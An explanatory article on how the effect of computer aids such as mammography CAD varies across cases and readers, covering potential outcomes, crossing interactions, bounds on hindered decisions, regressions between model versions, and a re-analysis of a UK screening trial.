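# How the effect of a computer aid varies from case to case, and what average effects can hide

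## What are a case, an aid and an average effect?

Many professionals now make decisions with a computer's advice. Software marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray or suggests a diagnosis, and a person makes the final decision. Researchers usually judge such an aid by its average effect, which is how often people are right with it minus how often they are right without it. That average can be zero even when the aid corrects some decisions and introduces errors into others. A re-analysis of a mammography trial describes this problem clearly, and breast screening is a convenient example for defining the terms.

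In breast screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Her mammogram is a case, meaning one item that needs a decision. The radiologist is called the reader, or the user outside medical imaging. An aid is a computer system that advises the person who makes the final decision. Here the aid is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious regions of an image for the reader to examine. Each mark is called a prompt. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, distinguishes two ways of using CAD. The reader either sees the prompts only after finishing an ordinary reading or has them available throughout.

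A recall decision has four possible outcomes. If the woman has cancer, recalling her is a true positive and not recalling her is a false negative, or missed cancer. If she does not have cancer, recalling her is a false positive and not recalling her is a true negative. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls. Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader does not recall.

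Suppose a reader without CAD sees 1,000 cases, of which 10 are cancers, and recalls 8 of the cancers and 99 of the 990 normal cases. Sensitivity is 8/10, or 80%, and specificity is 891/990, or 90%. Now suppose that with CAD the same reader would recall 9 of the cancers and 119 of the normal cases. Sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to about 88%. The total number of correct answers falls from 899 to 880, even though the reader finds one more cancer. Normal cases dominate the total because they far outnumber cancers, which is a good reason to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

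Whether a decision counts as right also depends on how long the case is followed. In an example from the glossary of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC, 2019), a reader judges a mammogram normal on January 1, and the next screening, on November 1, leads to a cancer diagnosis. The American College of Radiology follows every case for 365 days, so it counts the January reading as a false negative. BCSC ends follow-up at the second screening, so it counts the same reading as a true negative.

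### One decision, two potential outcomes

For one reader and one mammogram that contains a cancer, two results are possible in principle: what the reader would decide with the prompts and what the reader would decide without them. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result with the aid and Y(0) is the result without it, each scored 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of the aid on this decision is Y(1) − Y(0).

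| With the aid | Without the aid | Effect | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | Right either way |
| Right | Wrong | +1 | Aided decision |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | Hindered decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Wrong either way |

Only one of the two ever happens. If the reader uses the prompts and misses the cancer, the decision belongs in one of the two rows that begin with "wrong", but the record can't tell us which. The prompts may have drawn the reader's eye away from a cancer the reader would have caught unaided, or the reader might have missed it anyway. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat this as a missing-data problem because at least one potential outcome is missing for every unit. The statistician Paul Holland named it the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

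An obvious remedy is to show the reader the same mammogram twice, once with prompts and once without. This helps, but *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) points out that testing one person under both conditions runs into order effects. The reader may remember the image or be more practised by the second reading. For this reason the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions in which readers see the same cases.

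### Treating a decision as a probability

The same reader may also recall a borderline case on Monday and pass it on Thursday, even though the image and the software are the same. Fixed values of Y(1) and Y(0) therefore describe decisions on such cases poorly.

Statisticians differ on whether to build that variability into the definitions. *Flexible machine learning estimation* and much other work in the field assume exactly one outcome per person under each treatment. De Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, instead give each person a probability distribution of outcomes under each treatment. They take the difference between each person's average outcomes under the two treatments, and define the average effect as the mean of those differences. Fixed outcomes are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. The probabilistic version is more natural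 for human readers.

Let p0 be the probability that a given reader decides a given case correctly without the aid, and p1 the probability with it. The case-level effect is p1 − p0. It is specific to that reader and that case, and may differ for another reader of the same case.

A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. Say a reader catches a certain cancer 60% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with prompts, a case-level effect of +20 percentage points. Suppose the reader decides it once each way, and the two readings are independent. Then:

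- the reader is right both times with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%
- right only with the aid, 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%
- right only without it, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%
- wrong both times, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

The aid helps with this case, but about one in eight pairs of readings appears to show harm. When the aid has no effect on a case and both probabilities are 70%, apparent help and apparent harm each occur 21% of the time. One hindered decision is therefore poor evidence that the aid's effect on that case is negative.

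### From the case to the average

The average effect is the mean of the case-level effects over all the readers and cases of interest. Researchers can estimate it without seeing both potential outcomes of any one decision. If they assign prompts to readings at random, the readings with and without prompts differ only in the aid, apart from chance differences. The difference between the two groups' shares of correct decisions then estimates the average effect.

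A conditional effect is the average effect within a group of cases or users that share measured features, such as dense breast tissue or a reader's ten years of experience. It is more specific than the average over all cases and users, but less specific than the effect on a single case. When the outcome is either right or wrong, the conditional effect is the difference between the probability of being right with the aid and without it, for someone with those features.

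Four invented cancers, all seen by one reader, show how the three quantities relate.

| Case | Breast tissue | Right without the aid (p0) | Right with the aid (p1) | Case-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fatty | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| B | Fatty | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| C | Dense | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| D | Dense | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

The average effect is +10 points, and the conditional effect is also +10 points for both fatty and dense tissue. Case D is worse off with the aid, but an analyst who split the cases by tissue would conclude that the aid works equally well everywhere. A conditional effect always depends on which features someone measured, and showing the harm to D would take a feature that separates it from the rest. If the software marks the cancers in A, B and C but not the one in D, splitting the cases by whether the software marked the cancer gives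 about +17 points for the marked cancers and −10 for the unmarked one.

Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, put the same point into algebra, using schools that try out a new curriculum. In their simplest model each school has a measured feature x and an unmeasured feature u, both averaging zero across all schools. With a and b as constants, the effects are:

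- for one particular school, averaged over repetitions: τ + ax + bu
- for schools with the same measured feature: τ + ax
- for all schools: τ

Each step up the ladder averages out one more term. One of their illustrations uses τ = 0, a = 1 and b = −2. With these values, it is correct to say that the effect is −1 for a school with x = 1 and u = 1, +1 on average across schools with the same recorded characteristics (x = 1), and zero on average across all schools.

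Bynum and colleagues also distinguish a unit's average effect from its effect in one particular run of a study, which also depends on the day's circumstances and chance. For a mammogram, the average is the case-level effect, and the other is the effect when the mammogram is read on a particular day.

A case-level effect is very hard to measure because one person would have to read the same image many times, forgetting it after each reading. Researchers more often have many readers look at each case once or twice, then average over the readers. The average describes the aid's effect on that case for readers in general, but it can hide the fact that the prompts make a particular reader worse.

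The average effect also depends on which cases are included and, as Gelman and colleagues stress, on who is being averaged over. Laboratory reading studies often contain a far larger share of cancers than a screening clinic sees, because a realistic sample would need an enormous number of normal cases. An average over one mix of cases may not hold for another.

### Interactions in size and crossing interactions

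When an aid's effect differs between groups, statisticians call this an interaction between the aid and whatever defines the groups. One natural way to group cases is by difficulty, which can be measured as the proportion of unaided readers who decide the case wrongly. For example, a cancer missed by six in ten unaided readers has a difficulty of 60%.

In the first invented example the aid helps with both kinds of cancer, but much more with the hard ones:

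| Cancers | Right without the aid | Right with the aid | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| Hard | 40% | 70% | +30 points |

This is an interaction in size, which statisticians also call quantitative or ordinal. Whether it exists depends on the scale. If we count errors instead of right answers, the aid cuts them from 10% to 5% on easy cancers and from 60% to 30% on hard ones. It halves the errors in both groups, so there is no interaction in the ratio of errors. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call such interactions removable, and warn against removing one by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret. The choice of scale should follow the purpose. To estimate how many more cancers it would find, a screening programme needs the difference in percentage points, because the aid finds 30 more of every hundred hard cancers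 and 5 more of every hundred easy ones.

The second example behaves differently:

| Cancers | Right without the aid | Right with the aid | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Hard | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

With equal numbers of easy and hard cancers, readers are right 65% of the time with or without the aid, so the average effect is zero. This is a crossing interaction, in which the aid helps readers on one group of cancers and harms them on the other. On a graph of accuracy against difficulty, the aided and unaided lines cross. Changing the scale doesn't remove the interaction, because one group still gains and the other still loses on any scale where more right answers count as better.

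The usual technical term for a crossing interaction is qualitative interaction, but the literature uses that term more loosely. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, for example, also applies it when a treatment works in one group and has no effect in the other. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) calls that pattern "absence/presence", and uses "positive/negative" for a treatment that helps one group and harms the other. Only the positive/negative kind is a crossing interaction. The difference matters in practice because an aid that does nothing for hard cases wastes some of the reader's time, while one that makes readers less accurate on those cases leads to missed cancers.

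Berrington de González and Cox describe qualitative interactions as relatively rare, though usually of considerable interest when they occur. They advise formally testing whether chance could have produced the reversal. Both points are reasons to be cautious when real data produce a table like the second one.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

The value of such a table depends heavily on how someone arrived at it. Exploratory analysis searches data for patterns that nobody specified beforehand. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researchers wrote down first. The statistician John Tukey coined the term "exploratory data analysis" to mark the contrast. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), later studies were supposed to confirm promising exploratory results before anyone took them seriously as science.

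Suppose a trial of CAD finds no average effect. An analyst then splits the cases by tissue density, cancer size, reader experience and so on, making twenty splits in all. If the aid really has the same effect in every group, and each test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, the analyst should expect to find about one false "interaction" by chance. The search alone can't show whether an interaction it finds is real, but it was still worth making because it was the only way to find a real crossing interaction that nobody had predicted.

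Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, rate exploratory work high on sensitivity (finding what might work) and confirmatory work high on specificity (weeding out false positives). Researchers doing exploratory work keep their choice of groups, measures and methods open so that they can pick up unexpected results. In a confirmatory study, they fix those choices in advance, preferably in a public, dated plan, and test the hypothesis on different data from the data that suggested it. Presenting an exploratory finding as though it had been the hypothesis all along makes it look far more secure than it is, and Lange and colleagues note that hindsight can lead people to do this unintentionally.

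Most studies combine exploration and confirmation. A trial may test its main hypothesis as planned and then search for subgroups, and Lange and colleagues prefer to describe a continuum between pure exploration and strict confirmation. Independent confirmation requires testing a pattern, stated in advance, on data that played no part in finding it. Confirming that prompts harm readers' performance on hard cancers would therefore require at least new readings. An analyst who uses the same readings to pick out the hard cases and to measure the aid's effect must also account for regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again.

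## How can an average effect near zero hide harm?

An aid can change many decisions and still leave the number of right ones where it was. Decisions that are right with the aid are either right both ways or aided. Decisions that are right without it are either right both ways or hindered. Subtracting the share right without the aid from the share right with it cancels the decisions that are right both ways, which leaves a simple identity:

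average effect = P(aided) − P(hindered)

An average effect of zero therefore means only that the aid helps as many decisions as it hinders. Suppose readers decide 80 of every 100 cases correctly, with or without the aid. Both columns below fit that result.

| Decisions per 100 | The aid has no influence | The aid has large opposite influences |
|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 80 | 60 |
| Aided | 0 | 20 |
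| Hindered | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong either way | 20 | 0 |

A trial that assigned the aid at random would find about 80% against 80% in either situation, however many readings it included.

All four rows can be seen when two decision-makers judge the same cases separately. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares an AI system working alone with radiologists on 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer. Both found 205 of the cancers and both missed 145. The AI found 66 that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 38 that the AI missed. Sensitivity was 59.7% for the AI and 53.5% for the radiologists, and the 6.2-point gap is 66 minus 38, divided by 454. The two percentages alone don't show that switching from radiologists to the AI would mean missing 38 cancers that the radiologists found.

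### Several patterns behind one average

The same cancelling happens among case-level effects. Gelman and colleagues illustrate it with two "causal quartets", each a set of four graphs with the same average effect of 0.1. For a computer aid, that would be +10 percentage points. In the first quartet, the effects vary unpredictably:

- every case gains 10 points
- gains range from 0 to 20 points, and no case loses
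- effects vary widely, and some cases lose
- most cases are unaffected and a few gain a lot

In the second quartet, the effect depends on something measurable in advance, which could be case difficulty for a computer aid. The effect may rise in a straight line, stay at zero up to a threshold and then climb, climb and level off, or be large only in a middle zone. The last pattern is plausible for CAD, because readers don't need help with obvious cancers and the software may miss the faintest ones too.

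The name refers to four scatterplots that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973, which share the same summary statistics but look completely different. Researchers can't plot individual effects in the same way, because they can't observe them.

If the average effect is exactly zero and the effects differ at all between cases, some must be negative, although they may be too small to matter. With an average of +10 points, effects can vary a good deal without any being negative.

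Gelman and colleagues also describe a doctor who was planning a trial of a coronavirus drug and expected it to raise survival by 25 percentage points. If survival without the drug is 30%, the survival rates alone can't show how many patients the drug would kill. Among 1,000 patients, it could save 250 and kill none, which is the natural reading, with 300 living either way and 450 dying either way. It could also save 350 and kill 100, or even save 550 and kill 300.

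### How many decisions could an aid hinder?

Those extremes follow from a short argument. Let p0 and p1 now stand for the shares of right decisions across a whole group of cases, without and with the aid, and let h be the hindered share. Every hindered decision is right without the aid, so h can't exceed p0. It is also wrong with the aid, so h can't exceed 1 − p1. By the identity, the aided share is p1 − p0 + h. Since that can't be negative, h must be at least p0 − p1. Together:

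max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

If p0 and p1 are both 0.8, the hindered share lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this share the fraction negatively affected and proves that the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow them. Splitting the cases by features known beforehand can, because an analyst can then bound each group separately and average the results. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard:

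| Cases | p0 | p1 | Lowest possible h | Highest possible h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard half | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All, averaging the two halves | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Overall accuracy is still 80% with or without the aid, but now the aid must be hindering at least 5% of decisions. There is no uncertainty about the easy half because readers with the aid never get those cases wrong. Kallus shows that data can determine the fraction exactly only when, as in the easy half, everyone in a group would get the same result under at least one of the two options.

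Given these figures, using the aid only on easy cases would raise accuracy to 85%. Kallus considers policies of this kind, which give each group the option with the better average. Such a policy may harm nobody, but the data can rarely prove it. In this example, up to 30% of the hard cases could be ones that readers would get right only with the aid.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, object that the ends of the range require extreme circumstances. For the hindered share to reach 20% when accuracy is 80%, no decision can be wrong both ways, so the aid would have to rescue every case that defeats an unaided reader. For it to be zero, the aid must change no decision at all from right to wrong or wrong to right. Between these ends, the hindered share depends on ρ, the correlation between being right with the aid and being right without it:

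h = p0(1 − p1) − ρ√[p0(1 − p0)p1(1 − p1)]

With both rates at 0.8, the hindered share is 0.16 × (1 − ρ), which is 16% if ρ is 0, 8% if ρ is 0.5, and zero only if ρ is 1. Wu and colleagues regard a correlation of at least zero as a mild assumption in medicine, since a patient's underlying health affects the outcome under either treatment. Similarly, a faint cancer is hard to see with or without prompts. The assumption lowers the upper bound from 20% to 16%, and applying it separately to the easy and hard halves gives a range of 5% to 14%. The assumption could fail, though, if readers follow the software closely and its strengths and weaknesses are the reverse of their own.

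Under their formula, the smaller an aid's benefit, the higher the correlation must be for it to be possible that no decision is hindered. A correlation of about 0.58 is enough when an aid raises accuracy from 25% to 50%, but it has to be at least 0.995 if the odds of being right rise by only 1%.

Not all of these hindered decisions are harm caused by the aid, because readings vary by chance, and some decisions would count as hindered even if the aid had no effect on any case. Chance could account for the entire 16% when ρ is 0. The lower bound of 5% in the split example is stronger evidence of harm, because it comes from a 10-point fall in accuracy on the hard half, and accuracy there can't fall unless the aid makes it worse on some cases. An analyst with real data would still have to check that the fall is larger than chance would produce.

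Outcomes with more than two values can reveal harm that an average hides. If a programme leaves average income unchanged but produces more poor people and more rich people, some people must have lost income and others gained it. The bounds in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Kaji and Cao, 2025) use only the distributions of outcomes with and without a treatment. Applied to a randomised welfare reform in Connecticut, they showed that the reform led some workers to increase their hours and others to cut theirs. A right-or-wrong outcome contains less information, which is why measured features of the cases matter so much for computer aids.

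### How the mix of cases changes the average

In the split example, the aid adds 10 percentage points on easy cases and subtracts 10 on hard ones. Its average effect is zero only because easy and hard cases are equally common. If s is the share of hard cases, the average effect is 10 − 20s percentage points.

| Share of hard cases | Right without the aid | Right with the aid | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
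| 20% | 86% | 92% | +6 points |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | −6 points |

The aid's effect on easy cases is the same in all three rows, and so is its effect on hard cases. A study with equal numbers of each would report no average effect, but a clinic with mostly easy cases would benefit from the aid, and a referral centre with mostly hard ones would do worse with it. Gelman and colleagues recommend poststratification, which means estimating the effect for each kind of case and then weighting the estimates by the proportions expected in the new setting.

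Reweighting works only if the effect on each kind of case stays the same when the mix of cases changes, and it may not. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with two neighbouring categories of BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion on breast images. A developer builds a model where the less suspicious category outnumbers the other by 90 to 10, and a clinic uses it where the ratio is 60 to 40. For one image, the model gives a 70% probability of the less suspicious category. The correct figure at the clinic is 28%, so the other category is now more likely. A reader who relies on the model's label could therefore do worse on the same image at the clinic than where the model was built.

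Shifts like this occur in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial deployment of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where its output didn't affect patients' care. The data at those sites differed enough from the earlier data that the system needed new thresholds.

### When some errors cost more than others

Counting right answers treats every error as equally bad. Suppose an aid causes readers to miss five more cancers among 1,000 women but spares five healthy women a needless recall. The average effect on accuracy is zero, but almost everyone would call the aid harmful.

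Weighting the errors fixes this. If a missed cancer costs m and a needless recall costs r, the aid is worth using when

m × (extra cancers found) > r × (extra needless recalls)

In the earlier example, a reader using CAD finds one more cancer and recalls 20 more healthy women. The aid is worthwhile only if missing one cancer is worse than 20 needless recalls.

The Google study shows how much the weights can matter. Its retrospective part compared the AI alone with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was higher, 54.1% against 43.7%, and its specificity slightly lower, 94.3% against 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, the AI would find about 1.8 more cancers and raise about 9 more false alarms. That is about seven more errors in total, but the AI is the better choice for anyone who would accept five false alarms to find one more cancer.

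### Replacing one version of a model with another

The same arithmetic applies to software updates. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, uses the term negative flip for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The average gain from an update is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. The hidden rows of the table are easier to fill in here because developers can run both versions on the same cases.

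Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, did this for search tools that find passages to answer questions. On 3,452 questions, an older keyword method put a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600, and a newer neural method did so for 2,959. The newer method fixed 1,422 of the older method's failures but broke 63 of its successes. The negative flip rate is therefore 1.8% of all questions, by the definition in *Positive-Congruent Training*, or 3.9% of the older method's successes, by Irankhah and Arif's definition. Every replacement they tested was better on average but broke some earlier successes.

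A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the version labels, this procedure flagged no questions.

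| Upgrade | Type of question | Average change | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
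| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so everyday work may show less change. Some of the losses are due to formatting. Under more lenient scoring, the 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrinks to 0.04 points, although the stricter score is the one that matters when a program has to parse the output.

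Their data also show that a single run is an unreliable guide to which questions got worse. When they drew one answer per question from each model, they saw 175 negative flips across all the comparisons. Only 87 of these were on questions that had reliably got worse, and 8 were on questions that had reliably improved.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar split in Qwen, a much smaller model. The newer version scored 2.8 points higher on 2,000 questions, but it was reliably better on 15.3% of them and reliably worse on 12.7%. This evidence is weaker because shuffling the version labels could produce as many apparent losses. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, when the two models are closer in performance. Small average gains may therefore deserve particular suspicion.

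Mammography software shows the same pattern. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a commercial system on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The examinations included 200 that came before interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that didn't find them. The older version gave 90 of these 200 its highest risk score and the newer version 89, although 23 examinations had moved up to the highest score and 24 had dropped out of it. Both radiologists had judged 20 of those 24 normal, so the older version's score might have been the only warning. The newer version did better on cancers that radiologists had found at screening, with 58 moving up and 11 down. These are changes in the software's scores, so we can't tell from them how many decisions would have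 changed.

An update can also harm decisions by changing when users should trust the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that people learn this from experience. A more accurate version that fails in new places can mislead them, so that the person and the system perform worse together. Bansal and colleagues propose penalising new errors during training. However, *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that updates that preserve more of the old version's correct answers tend to improve less overall.

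Sending risky cases back to the old model involves a similar trade-off. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested this with the riskiest 10% of cases in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. It repairs some negative flips but also loses some of the new model's correct answers. Of the three examples they discuss in most detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

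### When the average is the right quantity

A hospital can rely on the average effect if it must adopt one policy for every case, counts all errors equally and expects the same mix of cases as the study. Under those conditions, an aid that changes no decisions and an aid that corrects 20 but spoils 20 others lead to the same number of errors. The hospital may still care which patients those errors affect. Kallus gives fairness as one reason to look beyond the average, and it is a strong reason if the spoiled decisions fall mostly on one group of patients.

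Researchers also have a practical reason for usually reporting averages. Gelman and colleagues note that estimating an interaction can take 16 times as many observations as estimating an average effect. Comparing the effects in two equal halves of a study doubles the standard error. If the difference between those effects is also only half as large as the average effect, the study needs four times the precision, and so 16 times the data. A large crossing interaction takes less data to detect. In the split example, the effects on easy and hard cases differ by 20 points, and detecting that difference takes about as many readings as detecting an average effect of 10 points.

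## What did the re-analysis of a mammography trial find?

A research programme of the UK's National Health Service commissioned the trial to find out whether CAD would help the people who read screening mammograms. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) report in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* that 50 readers took part at five screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. Thirty were radiologists, 15 were radiographers who also read films, and five were breast clinicians. All received training in the R2 ImageChecker, a commercial CAD system, and saw its prompts on a printed sheet.

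Every reader judged the same 180 cases twice, once with the prompts and once without, in an order drawn at random for each reader. The set contained 120 normal cases and 60 cancers, 40 of which screening had found. The other 20 were interval cancers, and for these the readers saw the earlier films, which a panel of experts had reviewed and classed as false negatives.

The prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD. For specificity it was 81% to 86% without CAD and 81% to 87% with it. Taylor and colleagues also found no evidence that the prompts affected able and less able readers differently. They suggested that the software raised too many false alarms and was relatively poor at finding subtle cancers, and that its prompts couldn't help a reader decide what a suspicious area was.

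For *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) obtained the trial's raw data and asked whether the average hid gains for some readers and cases and losses for others. The trial suited this question because each reader had examined all the cases both with and without CAD, and the researchers knew of no other study with this design.

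### How the re-analysis works

The re-analysis covers only the 60 cancers, so it concerns only sensitivity. Povyakalo and colleagues described each reading by two numbers, both taken from the sessions without CAD.

The difficulty of a cancer, d, is the share of readers who missed it. All 50 readers recalled the same 18 of the 60 cancers, so those 18 have d = 0. The average difficulty was 0.24.

A reader's skill, s, is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which Povyakalo and colleagues call discriminating ability. A reader who recalls every case has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so s = 0. A reader who makes no mistakes has s = 1, and one with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% has s = 0.65. Among the 50 readers, s ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

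The next step was to estimate p, the probability that a reader of skill s recalls a cancer of difficulty d. Povyakalo and colleagues fitted one equation to the decisions without prompts and another to the decisions with them. Both are logistic regressions, which predict the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], so that p always stays between 0 and 1. Difficulty and skill enter on a similar scale:

x′ = log[(x + 0.5/k)/(1 − x + 0.5/k)]

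Here x is either d or s, and k is the number of cases or readers. The term 0.5/k keeps the result finite for cancers that nobody missed.

Nobody had specified the form of the equations beforehand. A stepwise procedure chose it from ten candidate terms: a constant, the first three powers of d′ and of s′, and three products of the two. It began with the constant, added whichever term helped most, dropped any term that had stopped helping, and ended when no change improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC is a measure of misfit plus 2 for every term, so a new term has to reduce the misfit by more than 2 to earn its place. The procedure arrived at these equations for the log-odds of a recall:

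- without prompts: a₀ + a₁d′ + a₃d′³ + a₅s′² + a₇d′s′
- with prompts: b₀ + b₁d′ + b₇d′s′ + b₉d′s′²

The estimated impact of CAD is the probability with prompts minus the probability without them. For example, for a reader with s = 0.51 and a cancer with d = 0.28, the equations give 75.0% with prompts and 66.3% without, an impact of +8.7 percentage points. Povyakalo and colleagues called an impact significant if the 95% confidence intervals of the two probabilities did not overlap. This rule is strict for any single point, but it doesn't correct for searching a whole map of points or for choosing the equations' terms from the same data.

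They checked the equations with a goodness-of-fit test, which found no significant mismatch with the observed decisions. They also modelled aided and hindered decisions directly and calculated P(aided) − P(hindered), which equals the average effect and so should give the same impact. The resulting map matched the original, as did the map from a larger model that kept every term up to the third order. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from one particular choice of equation, but they all use the same decisions, so they can't show whether it would appear in new readings.

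On the map, CAD appeared to help readers of moderate skill and hinder the best ones. Povyakalo and colleagues then used the map to divide the readers and the cancers into groups. They considered a line at s = 0.65 a good "ad hoc" separator between 6 highly discriminating readers and 44 less discriminating ones. A line at d = 0.5 divided the cancers into 45 easier and 15 harder ones. They then went back to the raw decisions and compared sensitivity with and without CAD for these groups.

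### The results, counted in decisions

| Readers | Cancers | Right without CAD | Change with CAD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | 1,776 of 1,977 (90%) | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 44 less discriminating | 15 harder | 193 of 659 (29%) | Not given |
| 6 highly discriminating | 45 easier | 248 of 269 (92%) | Not given |
| 6 highly discriminating | 15 harder | 36 of 89 (40%) | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

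As a percentage, the loss is about nine times the gain, but it applies to far fewer decisions. The gain applies to 44 readers and 45 cancers, or 1,980 pairs of reader and case, and 1.6% of those is about 32 extra recalls. The loss applies to six readers and 15 cancers, or 90 pairs, and 14.5% of those is about 13 lost recalls. The confidence intervals give a gain of between 6 and 55 recalls and a loss of between 3 and 23.

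Both intervals exclude zero, but they are too optimistic. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the boundaries where the map already showed an effect, and the map was based on the same decisions. Choosing boundaries this way tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this. The position of the boundary was also fairly uncertain. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, the team had put the point where CAD went from helping to hindering at a difficulty of about 0.6.

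A loss of 14.5 points takes the six best readers from 40% to about 26% on the harder cancers, slightly below the 29% the other 44 scored without aid. Some of that fall could be regression to the mean. Povyakalo and colleagues judged that this had not significantly influenced their results, but their argument needs separate examination.

These figures don't necessarily conflict with the finding that able and less able readers responded alike. Over all 60 cancers, the six best readers' loss of 13 recalls lowers their sensitivity by only 3.6 points, and the other readers' gain of 32 raises theirs by 1.2 points. A comparison of the two averages could easily miss this difference of about five points, because one of the averages comes from only six people.

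### Did opposite effects cancel out?

Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the trial showed no significant overall effect because systematic gains and losses cancelled out. Their headline figures only partly support this, since they show 32 recalls gained and 13 lost, a net gain of 19.

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, an earlier paper by the same team (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), gives complete counts. Readers recalled cancers 2,253 times out of 2,994 without prompts and 2,270 times with them, a net gain of 17 recalls, or 0.6 percentage points. This is close to the 19 left over, so the two groups with no published change must have contributed almost nothing between them.

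If the six best readers had lost nothing, the net gain would have been about 30 recalls, or 1.0 point. That would still not have been statistically significant, because the margin of error for the average effect is roughly ±1.3 points even if every pair of readings counts as independent. The average was close to zero mainly because the benefit to the other readers was small, not because harm to the best readers hid a clear benefit.

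The effect on sensitivity could have been much larger. Without CAD, readers missed cancers 741 times, and 314 of those misses were of cancers the software had marked correctly. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and missed no other cancers as a result of using CAD, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 points. With CAD, they still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times.

Decisions both with and without CAD are on record for 2,988 pairs of reader and cancer. The reader was right only with CAD in 220 of them, and only without it in 202. These similar counts could mean that the prompts helped in some cases and harmed in others, and that the effects nearly cancelled out. But a reader's decision on the same case can also change by chance, and nobody in the trial read a case twice under the same conditions, so we can't tell how many of these 422 changes the prompts caused.

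A better test splits the decisions by whether the software processed the case correctly. Its prompts were the same for every reader, so the readers' results did not influence the grouping. Alberdi and colleagues counted a cancer as correctly processed if at least one prompt fell on it, and a normal case if the software left it unmarked.

| Cases | Right only with CAD | Right only without CAD | Net change |
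|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Cancers not marked correctly | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| Normal cases left unmarked | 103 | 42 | +61 |
| Normal cases with false prompts | 443 | 495 | −52 |

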